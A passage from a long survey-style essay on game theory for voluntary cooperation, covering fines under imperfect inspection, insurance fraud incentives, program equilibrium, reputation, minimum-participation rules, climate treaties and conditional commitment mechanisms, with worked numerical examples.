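The paper's abstract presents rewards as consistently better, but its detailed comparisons are more mixed. In the game shown above, punishment usually led to slightly more coordination when the institution split its budget, by up to 7.5 percentage points. In a second game, where the high-benefit technology was worth half as much before costs, rewards led to as much as 31 points more coordination, although punishment led to 11 points more for some budgets.

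The best way to divide the budget also differed between the games. With a budget of 1 per player, paying firms to join reduced coordination in the first game when the institution spent the rest on rewards for compliance. In the second game, the institution could spend up to about 90% of its budget on payments for joining without much harm. Both results come from simulations with a few sets of payoffs, so they are a poor guide to how a real institution should divide its money.

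### Players who can walk away

*Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) examines what happens when players can commit to a prisoner's dilemma and then leave. Two cooperators get 1 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 2 while the cooperator gets −1. If either player leaves, both get a fixed amount between 0 and 1. Before playing, they can accept a commitment, which takes effect only if both accept and then costs each of them something.

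The option to leave made players slightly more willing to commit but did not make them cooperate. Even a small commitment cost reduced cooperation to almost nothing, and players left more often as the reward for leaving grew.

Song and Han then added an institution that rewards players who keep their commitments. Under a strict rule, only committed players who cooperate receive the reward. When players received 0.1 for leaving, cooperation became widespread once the reward reached about 0.75, even if committing greatly reduced a player's payoff. That is less than the reward of 1 a committed player would need to do as well by cooperating as by defecting.

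The payoffs suggest why a smaller reward can be enough. Players who commit and then cheat do better than those who commit and cooperate, but they bear the cost of committing even when they meet one another. Players who refuse to commit and always defect avoid that cost, so they can displace the cheats. Players who cooperate only under a commitment can then displace the refusers, because they lose nothing against them and gain from one another. When the reward is close to 1, cheats have such a small advantage that cooperators can remain common.

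Under a flexible rule, committed players who leave also receive the reward, and some commit just to collect it and then leave. The strict rule therefore produced more cooperation. But the flexible rule gave a higher average payoff when leaving was lucrative and the reward was 0.5 or less.

More cooperation did not always make the population better off. Cooperating is worth only 1 to each member of a pair, so if committing costs more than that, they lose overall. A large enough reward can still induce them to commit and cooperate. Song and Han leave rewards out of their measure of welfare because each reward costs the institution as much as it gives the player. By this measure, high commitment costs left the population with a net loss even when most players cooperated.

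## Enforcing commitments and verifying cooperation

Both of Avramopoulos's mechanisms require someone who can enforce commitments and a third party who can tell who cooperated. The discussion so far has assumed that the third party makes no mistakes and that everyone pays what they owe. Real inspectors miss some defectors and wrongly accuse some cooperators, and people who owe fines don't always pay.

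### Fines when the inspector makes mistakes

Suppose the vote in the two-player stag hunt has passed. An inspector then reports a defector with probability q and wrongly reports a cooperator with probability e. Anyone she reports pays a fine F. The average payoffs are:

| A voter's average payoff after the vote passes | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 10 − eF | −1 − eF |
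| Defects | −qF | −qF |

A voter who expects the other to defect should still cooperate if −1 − eF is more than −qF. If L is the loss from cooperating alone, the fine has to satisfy

(q − e)F > L

With a perfect inspector, this reduces to the earlier rule that the fine must exceed L. If L is 1, q is 0.8 and e is 0.05, F must exceed 1/0.75, or about 1.33. If the inspector reports cooperators as often as defectors, no fine is large enough to deter defection.

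Wrongful fines cost an honest member eF on average, so voting is worthwhile only if G, the gain from full cooperation, is more than eF. In this example eF is about 0.07 and G is 10, so the errors hardly matter. Substituting the smallest sufficient fine, L/(q − e), into this condition shows how good the inspector has to be:

e/q < G/(G + L)

In the two-player game the right-hand side is 10/11, so an inspector only slightly better than chance is enough. In the ten-player game, a lone cooperator loses 9 and each player gains 9 from full cooperation, so the inspector must report cooperators less than half as often as defectors.

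Suppose she reports half of all defectors and 30% of cooperators. The fine would have to be above 45, and an honest member would pay 13.5 on average in wrongful fines to gain 9, so nobody should vote for it. A fine of 15 would leave honest members with an average of 4.5 but give little protection, because a voter would still have to expect at least four of the other nine to cooperate, compared with five without a fine.

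Paying the fines to the other members would remove this obstacle on average, because honest members would receive as much from others' wrongful fines as they paid in their own. Deterrence would not weaken, since the amount a member receives depends on reports about the others. But each member would then profit from accusing the others.

### False claims on the insurance

Under Avramopoulos's insurance contract, anyone who buys cover must bear the cost of cooperating. Without this duty, in the two-player game where the premium is 0.1 and the payout is 1.2, Ann could buy cover, defect, and make 1.1 if Bob defected too, whereas cooperating with cover would earn her only 0.1. If Bob did the same as Ann, both would make 1.1 and neither would want to change, so the insurer would be paying them to stay in the worse equilibrium.

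The duty to cooperate is only as effective as the check that enforces it. Suppose the insurer uses the inspector who catches 80% of defectors and wrongly reports 5% of cooperators, and refuses to pay anyone she reports. If Bob openly defects, Ann earns 0.2 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 0.14 on average by defecting too and claiming she cooperated. Cooperating with cover earns her 0.95 × 1.2 − 1 − 0.1 = 0.04, so she does better by lying.

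The contract therefore also needs a fine, F. If r is the payout, an honest policyholder does better than a liar when (q − e)(r + F) > L, because a liar who is caught loses both the payout and the fine. Here F has to be above about 0.13. A fine of 0.2 would leave an honest policyholder with 0.03 and a liar with −0.02. But a fine above 0.8 would make honest cover worse than defecting, because an honest policyholder might be wrongly reported.

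False claims are more tempting in the ten-player game if the insurer pays a flat sum. That sum must exceed 9 plus the premium, so a successful liar would make more than the 9 she would get from full cooperation.

### Courts, deposits, peers and software

Avramopoulos thought that international commerce and contract law could hold networks in different countries to their commitments. The networks would then have to trust the judges, who know only what the parties can prove. Heller and Mohlin (2018), in *Observations on Cooperation*, name three limits on outside enforcement: incomplete contracts, facts that no outsider can verify, and court costs. Court costs matter most when the fine is small, because a party loses money if it spends 2 on a lawsuit to collect 1.34.

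A deposit ensures that penalties can be collected. *Payment Schemes from Limited Information with Applications in Distributed Computing* (2021) describes a general version that allows for unreliable evidence. Before play, each player deposits the largest penalty she could face. Afterwards she gets the deposit back, minus the penalty assigned to the signal received about the players' conduct. In the two-player stag hunt, each player might deposit 1.34 and get it back unless the inspector reported her.

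The players must trust whoever holds the deposits, and that person knows no more about their conduct than the inspector does. The players also need the money in advance. With the poor inspector in the ten-player game, each would have to deposit more than 45 to gain 9.

*Game Manipulators* (2023) points out that a notary could hold such a deposit, but a smart contract can do so without a third party. Players then have to trust the code and the security of the blockchain. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (2018) designs a sale in which both sides put down deposits. It notes that a smart contract can verify and constrain only what happens through the contract, and can influence other behaviour only by attaching payments to that behaviour.

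A smart contract could therefore hold 1.34 from each of two Internet networks, but it could not detect whether their routers were running the secure protocol. Someone would have to report that, and the networks would have to trust the reporter instead of the notary. The method works better for the investment games of Gudmundsson and Hougaard, in which cooperating means paying money into the contract. A wrongful fine is also harder to reverse under a smart contract than in court, where it can be appealed.

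Stronger enforcement does not always help the group. *Game Manipulators* studies offers of the form "pay me a fee, or I will pay you whenever you choose a particular action". These offers can distort a game at the players' expense, and the paper warns that smart contracts could make them more common. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) gives cases where extra contracts benefit only one or a few players.

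Avramopoulos was most attracted to enforcement by peers. Networks would review one another's conduct, and a coalition of them would slow down the traffic of any that broke their commitments. This would keep the Internet's development separate from international politics. However, networks would have to trust reviewers who may be competitors and who see only part of what they do. Slowing a neighbour's traffic also annoys a network's own customers, so each member of the coalition would rather leave the punishment to the others.

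### Paying the inspector, and bribing her

Inspections cost money, so an organiser may want to check only some members. If the inspector checks each one with probability a, the condition for the fine becomes a(q − e)F > L. Halving the number of checks requires doubling the fine. An honest member still pays eL/(q − e) in wrongful fines on average, because each fine is twice as large but half as likely. Rare checks with large fines therefore seem to save money, provided that members can afford to pay the fines.

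Insurance needs even fewer checks, because the insurer has to inspect only people who make claims. A policyholder who secretly defected while everyone else cooperated would lose the premium and miss out on the gains from cooperating, so the insurer doesn't need to look for her. If the insurance works as predicted, nobody makes a claim and the insurer pays for no inspections. The economist Robert Townsend found a similar pattern in lending in 1979. If only the borrower can see how a project turned out and an audit is expensive, then under certain assumptions the best contract is ordinary debt, and the lender audits only when the borrower defaults.

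Bribery makes large fines less effective. A caught defector would pay the inspector anything up to the fine, F, for a clean report, and an inspector who expects to lose B by taking a bribe will accept anything above B. Raising the fine above B therefore guarantees no extra deterrence, because the defector may be able to settle for little more than B. If the inspector in the two-player game checked people only 10% of the time, the fine would have to be above 13.3 to deter defection. She would also have to expect to lose about 13.3 by taking a bribe, although the loss she is there to prevent is only 1.

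She could also demand money from honest members by threatening to report them falsely. If she keeps the fines, she gains from reporting cooperators, and if the members can replace her, she has a reason to overlook defectors.

### Reading a strategy before play

Players would not need an inspector if they could read one another's plans in advance. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considers a game in which each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. He proposes a program that cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise.

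In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Bob get 10 each if both submit Tennenholtz's program. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 0, instead of the 12 she would get by defecting against a cooperator. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and nobody pays a fine. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can make any outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player at least as much as she could secure when all the others were trying to minimize her payoff.

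Under ex post verification, a player acts, a third party finds out what she did, and a penalty follows. When players instead submit programs that can read each other, each program is both a player's commitment and the evidence of it, and the penalty is the other program's choice of action. Nobody has to measure an investment or collect money. But something must still ensure that the program a player shows is the one that decides for her, and that its decision is carried out. Tennenholtz notes that the computer running the programs need not be the authority that carries out the actions.

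In the stag hunt, Tennenholtz's program works much like X, the strategy of voting and then cooperating only if the vote passes. It gets 10 against a copy of itself and 0 against anything else. Both players submitting programs that always defect is still an equilibrium, although a weak one. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that every equilibrium in which players don't randomize remains an equilibrium when they submit programs, whatever the programs can see of each other. Letting programs read each other makes conditional promises credible but doesn't ensure that players make them.

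The program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which is a serious weakness. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one player's code would make the other's program defect.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) avoids this by having programs prove things about each other. One such program cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. A defector can never exploit it, because no valid proof can show that a defector will cooperate.

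*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) shows that two copies of this program cooperate with each other if they can search through long enough proofs. The result is not obvious, since each copy cooperates only if it can first prove that the other will. It follows from Löb's theorem, which says that if a logical system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. Here the statement is that both programs cooperate. If there were a proof of it, both programs would find the proof and cooperate. So the statement would be true if it were provable, and by Löb's theorem a proof exists.

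The opposite program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more trusting. Duclaux and colleagues explain this by a symmetry. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout turns one program into the other and turns each proof into another of the same length. They also used this symmetry to answer a question that Critch and colleagues had left open, showing that when the two programs meet, the one that requires proof of cooperation defects and the other cooperates.

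Searching for proofs may be impractical if the other program is complicated. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other program and copies what it does. When two copies play each other, each simulates the other, and the nested simulations continue until one cooperates without running another simulation. Every earlier program then copies that choice, so both cooperate. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates only with probability ε, so in the stag hunt it loses ε on average.

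Programs that use different methods can still cooperate. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that Oesterheld's program cooperates with three kinds of proof-based program, though with one of them only if ε is small enough. The three also cooperate with one another. Tennenholtz's program cooperates with none of the four.

Simulation is also harder in larger groups. With three players, each program must simulate two others, each of which simulates two more, and the number of simulations can grow without end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. The programs can then support almost all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's can. They also proved that without shared random numbers,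 programs that rely on simulation cannot support some of those outcomes.

In practice, a reader may misunderstand a program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, asked language models to predict from the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated. The best model was right 88% of the time, and 84% when the researchers scrambled all the names in the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better.

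Reading another player's program is useless if that player can change what it does without changing what the reader sees, just as an inspector is useless if he reports cooperators as often as defectors. Duclaux and colleagues proved that when both players can make such hidden changes, the only pure-strategy equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game. In one of their examples, a player can test the other's program only on certain inputs, so the program can defect on all the others.

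### Cooperation without an enforcer

Reputation often leads people to cooperate with strangers without contracts or inspectors. In Heller and Mohlin's model, members of a large population meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma, and each first sees a few of her partner's past actions against other people. A small minority behave in a fixed way, such as choosing at random, whether or not it benefits them.

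In one example, two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 2 and her partner gets −3. Each player sees two of her partner's past actions. Cooperation is stable if everyone outside the minority cooperates after seeing no defections and defects after seeing two, and if, after seeing one, one in six of them defects and the rest cooperate.

Players respond to a single visible defection by defecting one time in six because, at that rate, the gain from defecting equals the expected loss from a damaged reputation. A partner with one visible defection has a 1/6 chance of defecting again. Defecting against this partner gains 1 if the partner cooperates and 3 if the partner defects, which is 4/3 on average. About two later partners will see that defection, and one in six of them will respond by defecting. Each response lowers the player's payoff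 by 4, so the expected loss is 2 × 1/6 × 4, which is also 4/3. If nobody punished a single defection, players could safely cheat now and then, but if everyone did, each defection would provoke about two more and defection would spread through the population.

This works only if people gain more by defecting against a defector than against a cooperator. Otherwise they gain most by defecting against partners with good records, and Heller and Mohlin proved that universal defection is then the only stable outcome. The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 10, −1, 12 and 0 fails this condition, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

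Giving players different information can make cooperation possible there. If they see whether both sides cooperated in each of their partner's sampled encounters, or see what both sides did, cooperation is possible when a lone defector gains less than half of what the victim loses. In this game, the defector gains 2 and the victim loses 11. If players see less, only how their partner treated people who cooperated, cooperation can be stable in every prisoner's dilemma, because punishing a defector no longer harms anyone's reputation.

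Heller and Mohlin's results hold even if people occasionally misread the records, but universal defection is always an equilibrium too. The model also requires people to have a long history of similar encounters, which a network operator deciding once whether to install a new protocol does not have.

Reputation also depends on accurate records. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) was partly motivated by restaurants that pay customers to remove bad reviews. Pei cites research showing that only 0.07% of eBay reviews were negative, although surveys found far more dissatisfied customers. In Pei's model, players can erase the record of their latest action, so their reputations never get worse and they cooperate only to improve them. Reputations can improve only a limited number of times, and players whose reputations can't improve further have no reason to cooperate.

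Pei proved that players who stay in such a community for long enough almost always defect in a prisoner's dilemma, even if erasing evidence slightly lowers their payoff. The result does not carry over directly to the stag hunt, where defecting is not always the better choice. But if anyone can get a clean record by erasing evidence, that record would do little to reassure a hunter that her partner will cooperate.

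## Voluntary participation when free riding pays

Insurance fails in a prisoner's dilemma because insured players would still rather defect. But the binding vote can bring about cooperation between two players, though the argument takes an extra step and the penalty must be larger.

The table shows the voting game for the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting against a cooperator has a payoff of 12. As before, players who choose A or D do not vote. X players vote, then cooperate only if the vote passes, while Y players vote and cooperate whether or not it passes.

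| A player's own payoff | Other chooses A | Other chooses D | Other chooses X | Other chooses Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses A | 10 | −1 | −1 | 10 |
| Chooses D | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Chooses X | 12 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Chooses Y | 10 | −1 | 10 | 10 |

D strictly dominates A, because a player who has not voted is always better off defecting. X weakly dominates Y, because they do equally well if the vote passes and X does better if it fails. X dominates D only after we eliminate Y, because D gets 12 from a Y player, who cooperates even after a failed vote. X then does as well as D against A and D, and gets 10 instead of 0 against X. Both players therefore vote, the vote passes and both cooperate. Every order of elimination leaves only X, whereas in the two-player stag hunt some orders left players who cooperated without voting.

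After a successful vote, the penalty P now has to outweigh the temptation to defect as well as the fear of cooperating alone. Cooperating is strictly dominant only if P exceeds 2, the gain from defecting against a cooperator. A penalty of 1.5 would remove the fear but not the temptation, leaving the players in a version of Chicken, where each wants to defect if the other cooperates. A penalty below 1 would have no effect, whereas in a stag hunt even a small penalty helps. With the inspector who reports 80% of defectors and 5% of cooperators, the fine would have to exceed about 2.67, twice as much as in the stag hunt.

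Enforcement must also last longer in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt. Once everyone in a stag hunt is cooperating, they will continue even if enforcement ends, but in a prisoner's dilemma they would start defecting as soon as it did.

### Promises that depend on other promises

The vote offers players a single conditional promise. In *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues worked out what two players could achieve with a much wider choice of promises.

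Conditional promises can be impossible to keep together. Suppose two shops each advertise a television for $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements, since each price would have to be $50 below the other. If one player promises to do whatever the other does, and the other promises to do the opposite, no outcome fits both promises.

Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting promises depend on the other player's promise but not on the action that results from it. They define a commitment device as anything a player puts in charge of her action, such as an agent, an advertisement or a contract. Each device must specify exactly one action for every device the other player might choose. The shops could meet this condition if each advertisement stated a price and a rule for responding to the competitor's posted price. If both posted $500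 and promised to sell for $50 less than the other's posted price, both would sell at $450, and neither would have to respond again.

Their example of such devices is a divorce in which each spouse can hire a lawyer. Tough lawyers always defect. Flexible lawyers cooperate with other flexible lawyers and defect against everybody else. With the payoffs above, the game looks like this:

| A spouse's own payoff | Other hires flexible lawyer | Other hires tough lawyer | Other has no lawyer, cooperates | Other has no lawyer, defects |
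|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires flexible lawyer | 10 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Hires tough lawyer | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| No lawyer, cooperates | −1 | −1 | 10 | −1 |
| No lawyer, defects | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Whatever the other spouse does, hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other option, so both spouses hire one and both cooperate. A flexible lawyer works much like X, but the argument here needs only one round of elimination because no option resembles Y.

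The last two rows keep the scheme voluntary. Kalai and colleagues require that a player can take any of her original actions without committing, and that the other player's device cannot detect which one she has taken. A flexible lawyer can respond to the other spouse having no lawyer, but not to whether that spouse is about to cooperate. If neither player commits, they play the original game.

Commitment devices can have the same flaw as the Punishing Mediator. A player who refuses to commit may end up worse off than if commitments had been impossible, because the other player's device may punish her for refusing.

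### Almost any outcome can become an equilibrium

Kalai and colleagues proved that a single set of devices can sustain any possible pair of average payoffs, provided that each player gets at least what she could secure against an opponent trying to minimise her payoff. The same condition applies to Tennenholtz's programs. Game theorists call such a result a folk theorem, after a similar one about patient players who meet repeatedly.

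Consider two firms deciding whether to enter a market:

| Ann's payoff, Bob's payoff | Bob enters | Bob stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Ann enters | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| Ann stays out | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each firm can guarantee itself 1 by entering. Tossing a coin to decide who enters would give each 5 on average, but the loser would still want to enter.

In the proof, each player submits a description of a lottery, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the two lotteries match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole-number part and use the result to pick the outcome. Suppose both firms submit the coin toss, with Ann entering if the result is below 0.5. If she submits 0.7 and Bob submits 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the result is 0.3 and Ann enters. If the lotteries do not match, each firm takes its fallback action, which here is to enter.

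Neither firm can gain by deviating. If Ann names a different lottery, Bob enters and she gets at most 1. If she changes her number while Bob picks his at random, every result is still equally likely, so her chances stay the same. Firms that randomised separately, as in Tennenholtz's program equilibria, could get at most about 2.78 each. Whoever sets up the devices needs to know which actions are possible but not what the players want.

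The theorem's generality is also a weakness, because these devices give the prisoner's dilemma infinitely many equilibria instead of one. One is a lottery in which Ann defects and Bob cooperates ten times out of eleven, and both cooperate the other time. Ann gets about 11.8 on average and Bob gets 0. Bob gains nothing by refusing, because Ann would then defect and he could get at most 0. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium, and it is the outcome when the players name different lotteries.

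The players have therefore replaced a free-riding problem with a coordination problem. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction requires a lot of coordination. They suggest a default lottery, such as the one with the highest total payoff, which players could accept without having to describe it. The vote avoids this problem because it has only one proposal.

Some of the new equilibria are also bad for everyone else. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research showing that when every seller promises to match its competitors' prices, charging the monopoly price can become a dominant strategy.

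Their proof covers two players who know each other's payoffs. Peters and Troncoso Valverde (2012), in *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms*, extended the result to seven or more players with private information. Players commit to following the others' recommendations, and if someone departs from the plan, the others recommend punishing him. Each player publishes her private information in code before she knows whether there will be anyone to punish. The code has two keys, and she gives each key to three different players so that one liar cannot distort the message. The proof therefore needs at least seven players, counting her and the six key holders.

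### Five players and a public good

With more than two players, someone can stay out of an agreement and still benefit from it. Suppose five players can each contribute to a public good. A contribution costs the contributor 1 and returns 0.4 to every player, including the contributor. Each player therefore loses 0.6 by contributing, whatever the others do, but if all five contribute, each gains 1.

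| Number of contributors | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each contributor | – | −0.6 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Payoff to each free rider | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | – |

Now suppose players can join a group whose members must contribute. A group needs at least three members to gain. If exactly three join, none of the five players wants to switch. A member who left would get 0 instead of 0.2, because the other two would lose by contributing and would give up. A free rider who joined would get 0.6 instead of 1.2. Larger groups shrink, because a member who leaves a group of four gets 1.2 instead of 0.6, and one who leaves a group of five gets 1.6 instead of 1.

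*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2006) proves a general version of this result. In the model, players first say whether they are willing to join an organisation that punishes members who do not contribute. The organisation forms only if all the willing players then agree to set it up, and everybody then chooses how much to contribute. In the only strict equilibrium, the organisation has just enough members to make it worthwhile for them, and everyone else free rides.

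A more expensive organisation can leave the players better off. If running it cost 0.9 in total, shared equally, three members would each lose 0.1, so the smallest workable group would have four members rather than three. The five players would then gain 3.1 in total after costs, compared with 3 when the organisation is free.

Okada had reached a similar conclusion earlier, in *Social Development Promoted by Cooperation* (1999). In that model, the participants randomly choose one of themselves to enforce cooperation and pay that person a wage. The enforcer does not contribute, so the smallest workable organisation in the five-player game would consist of three contributors and an enforcer, leaving one free rider. Okada used the model to argue that societies develop through cooperation that self-interested people organise and pay for themselves. How far a society develops depends partly on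 the cost of enforcement, and a population smaller than the minimum organisation does not develop at all.

The theory does not predict who will volunteer. Ten different groups of three are possible in the five-player game, and everyone would rather be one of the two free riders. If each player joins with the same probability, joining and staying out are equally good when that probability is about 31%. A group of three or more then forms only about 18% of the time. With ten players, each joins with a probability of about 11%, and a group forms about 8% of the time. As the number of players grows, each player's probability of joining approaches zero.

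### Refusing to go ahead without everyone

A minimum participation rule can make free riding unprofitable. If the agreement takes effect only when all five players join, any player who stays out blocks it and gets 0 instead of 1. The unanimous vote works the same way, and the elimination argument for two players also applies to five.

Lower thresholds do not work here as they did in the ten-player stag hunt. If three votes were enough, X would not dominate D, because a player who expected three others to vote would get 1.2 by abstaining and 0.6 by voting, whereas in a stag hunt she would want to join them.

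However, unanimity is hard to insist on. Suppose one player refuses to join. The other four can give up and get 0 each, or go ahead without her and get 0.6 each. If she expects them to go ahead, she will refuse, since she would get 1.6 by staying out and only 1 by joining. One of the remaining four can then reason the same way, and the group shrinks to three.

Kosfeld and colleagues found that groups of any size from the minimum upwards can still be equilibria if players plan to reject anything smaller. Setting up the organisation requires unanimity, so a player who expects another member to reject it loses nothing by rejecting it too. But rejecting a beneficial organisation is weakly dominated, because it changes the outcome only if all the other members accept, and then it leaves the player who rejects it worse off. In Kosfeld and colleagues' experiments, subjects often carried out the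 threat to reject smaller groups, though in later experiments by Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) institutions almost never formed in groups of eight or twelve.

Even if a court will enforce a contract under which the pledges lapse unless all five players sign, four of them can still sign a new contract the next day. To prevent this, the players would have to promise in advance never to do so, and someone would have to enforce that promise when they all wanted to break it. An outside sponsor who controls the project and offers it only once is in a better position to make the rule hold.

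A unanimity rule also lets a single player who will never join block the agreement for everyone else. In *Minimum participation rules for the provision of public goods*, Gerber, Neitzel and Wichardt (2013) compared a unanimity rule and a partial participation rule with a combination of the two, in which players first try for unanimity and settle for partial participation if that fails.

In the five-player game, the combined rule may lead players to block the first attempt in the hope of free riding on the second. Suppose the fallback is a group of three. If chance decides who contributes, each player can expect 0.6 from the fallback, which is less than the 1 she would get from full participation, so she should join at the first attempt. If one player is confident that the others will end up contributing, she can expect 1.2 from the fallback and will hold out. The combined rule therefore works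 best when nobody has a reputation for avoiding contributions.

### Bargaining among those who turn up

These results bear on the Coase theorem, which holds that people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements at no cost will reach an efficient outcome. It predicts that all five players will contribute, because that gives the highest total payoff.

Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, objected that Coasean bargaining assumes everyone takes part. If agreements are truly voluntary, people first decide separately whether to participate, and only those who do can bargain. In their public goods model, outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium. The vote has a similar weakness, since any fee for voting makes universal defection a strict equilibrium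 again. Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency, but using it means giving up the claim that voluntary agreements are enough.

In *Contributing or Free-Riding?* (2008), people decide whether to participate before the participants provide a public good. As the model adds more and more copies of the same people, the equilibrium amount of the public good shrinks to zero.

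One reply is that Dixit and Olson's objection matters much less for two players, because neither can free ride on an agreement between others. Kalai and colleagues' theorem gives a broader reply, since in their model efficient outcomes are equilibria even though commitment is voluntary. The two results differ mainly because of timing. Kalai and colleagues' players choose how to respond to a refusal before they know whether anyone will refuse, and cannot change their minds. Dixit and Olson's players bargain after learning who has stayed away, when it is too late to threaten them. Which model fits better depends on whether people can bind themselves in advance, which is likely to be harder with more people.

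### Treaties without a court

Governments have an additional problem, because no court above them can reliably make them keep their promises. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 1994 that an environmental treaty must therefore be self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He concluded that such treaties can attract many members only when they achieve little more than countries would have achieved without them.

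Suppose that each of ten countries gets a payoff equal to the total of all countries' emission cuts minus half the square of its own cut. If they all act alone, each cuts 1 unit and gets a payoff of 9.5. If the members of a treaty choose cuts that maximise their combined payoff, each cuts as many units as there are members.

| Members of the treaty | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff to each member | 10 | 11.5 | 14 | 50 |
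| Payoff to each outsider | 11.5 | 15.5 | 21.5 | – |

A country in a four-member treaty gets 14, but would get 15.5 if it left. A country in a three-member treaty gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves. The largest stable treaty therefore has three members, however many countries there are. With three members, no country gets more than 15.5, although each of the ten could get 50.

The countries could hold a treaty of ten together by threatening to abandon it if anyone left, since the country that left would then get only 9.5. But the other nine would get 41.5 each by carrying on without it, so the threat is hard to believe. The five players' unanimity rule has the same problem, but governments have no obvious outsider to make them carry out the threat.

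Another possible reply is that people are not purely selfish. *Public Goods Agreements with Other-Regarding Preferences* (Kolstad, 2011) considers agreements among people who also care about others' results. Such concern does not necessarily increase contributions. Suppose each of the five players values a gain of 1 to anyone else as much as a gain of 0.2 to herself. Each of two contributors would lose 0.2, but the other four players' payoffs would add up to 2.2, which is worth 0.44 to her. Two players would therefore be willing to contribute by themselves. A group of three would then fall apart, because each member would know that the other two would carry on without her. Mild concern for others would reduce the number of contributors from three to two. If the players valued others' gains at more than 0.375 times their own, however, each would contribute without any agreement.

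### Promising a schedule of contributions

Heitzig (2025), in *Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments*, proposes a more flexible kind of commitment. Each player submits a function stating the most she will contribute for every combination of contributions by the others. She can choose any function as long as she never offers less when others contribute more. The mechanism selects the largest contributions consistent with everybody's functions, and these become binding.

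The simplest function is a step function, such as "I will contribute 1 if the other four each contribute 1, and otherwise nothing." If all five players submit it, their promises are consistent with both full contribution and no contribution. Gudmundsson and Hougaard's matching rules have the same ambiguity, which Heitzig removes by having the mechanism choose the outcome. He shows that if it chose the smallest consistent contributions, every equilibrium in step functions would result in no contributions.

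Heitzig illustrates the mechanism with the package of concessions that seven governments agreed to in Bonn in 1978. In his reconstruction, the United States offers to free its oil price if France cuts tariffs, France offers to cut tariffs if Germany stimulates growth, and Germany offers to stimulate growth if Britain cuts tariffs. Britain's offer depends on Japan, Japan's on Canada, and Canada's on the United States. No government has to move first, because the mechanism finds the full set of concessions that satisfies every condition.

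This mechanism has many equilibria, as do the repeated games covered by the folk theorem. Heitzig's first theorem proves that any contributions can be a Nash equilibrium outcome if they leave every player at least as well off as she would be without commitments. His second theorem concerns strong equilibria, in which no group of players could jointly change their promises to the benefit of all its members. The outcomes of these equilibria are exactly the core, the set of outcomes that no group could improve on for all its members if everyone outside it contributed nothing extra.

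The core rules out waste but not free riding. In the five-player game with all-or-nothing contributions, the outcome in which nobody contributes is not in the core, because all five players would gain by contributing together. But an outcome with three contributors and two free riders is in the core, because any change that helped the contributors would hurt at least one free rider. The core contains the outcomes with three, four or five contributors.

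Heitzig also shows how players might find the core. They start by promising nothing and take turns revising their functions. Each player picks the outcome she likes best among those the others' functions allow, then offers to accept anything at least as good for her. Heitzig proves that the outcome is in the core after everyone has had one turn.

The order in which people make commitments strongly affects how much each of them gains. Suppose Ann and Bob each get a payoff equal to the total of their contributions minus half the square of their own. Without commitments, each contributes 1 and gets 1.5. Now suppose Ann commits first. As Bob has promised nothing, she offers to make any contribution that, given his, leaves her with at least 1.5. Bob then picks the combination that is best for him, in which she contributes about 2.26 and he about 1.79. He gets 2.44 and she still gets 1.5, although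 both could have had 2 by contributing 2 each.

In the five-player game, the same procedure leads back to the smallest group. The first three players end up promising to contribute if two others do. The fourth and fifth promise nothing because they see that the group will go ahead without them. If players could contribute fractions, the fourth would give 0.5 and the fifth 0.25, raising the total to 3.75, but going last would still be better.

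Heitzig recognises that players who move early would regret offering so much, so he also considers players who randomly choose a schedule somewhere between a step function and the more generous one. For this case he proved only that if the outcomes converge, they almost certainly converge to the core. He conjectures that they do converge, and his evidence is that nearly all of 100 simulations of three countries cutting emissions over 30 years came close to the core. The statement in his introduction that simple learning dynamics converge to core outcomes is therefore too strong for this case.

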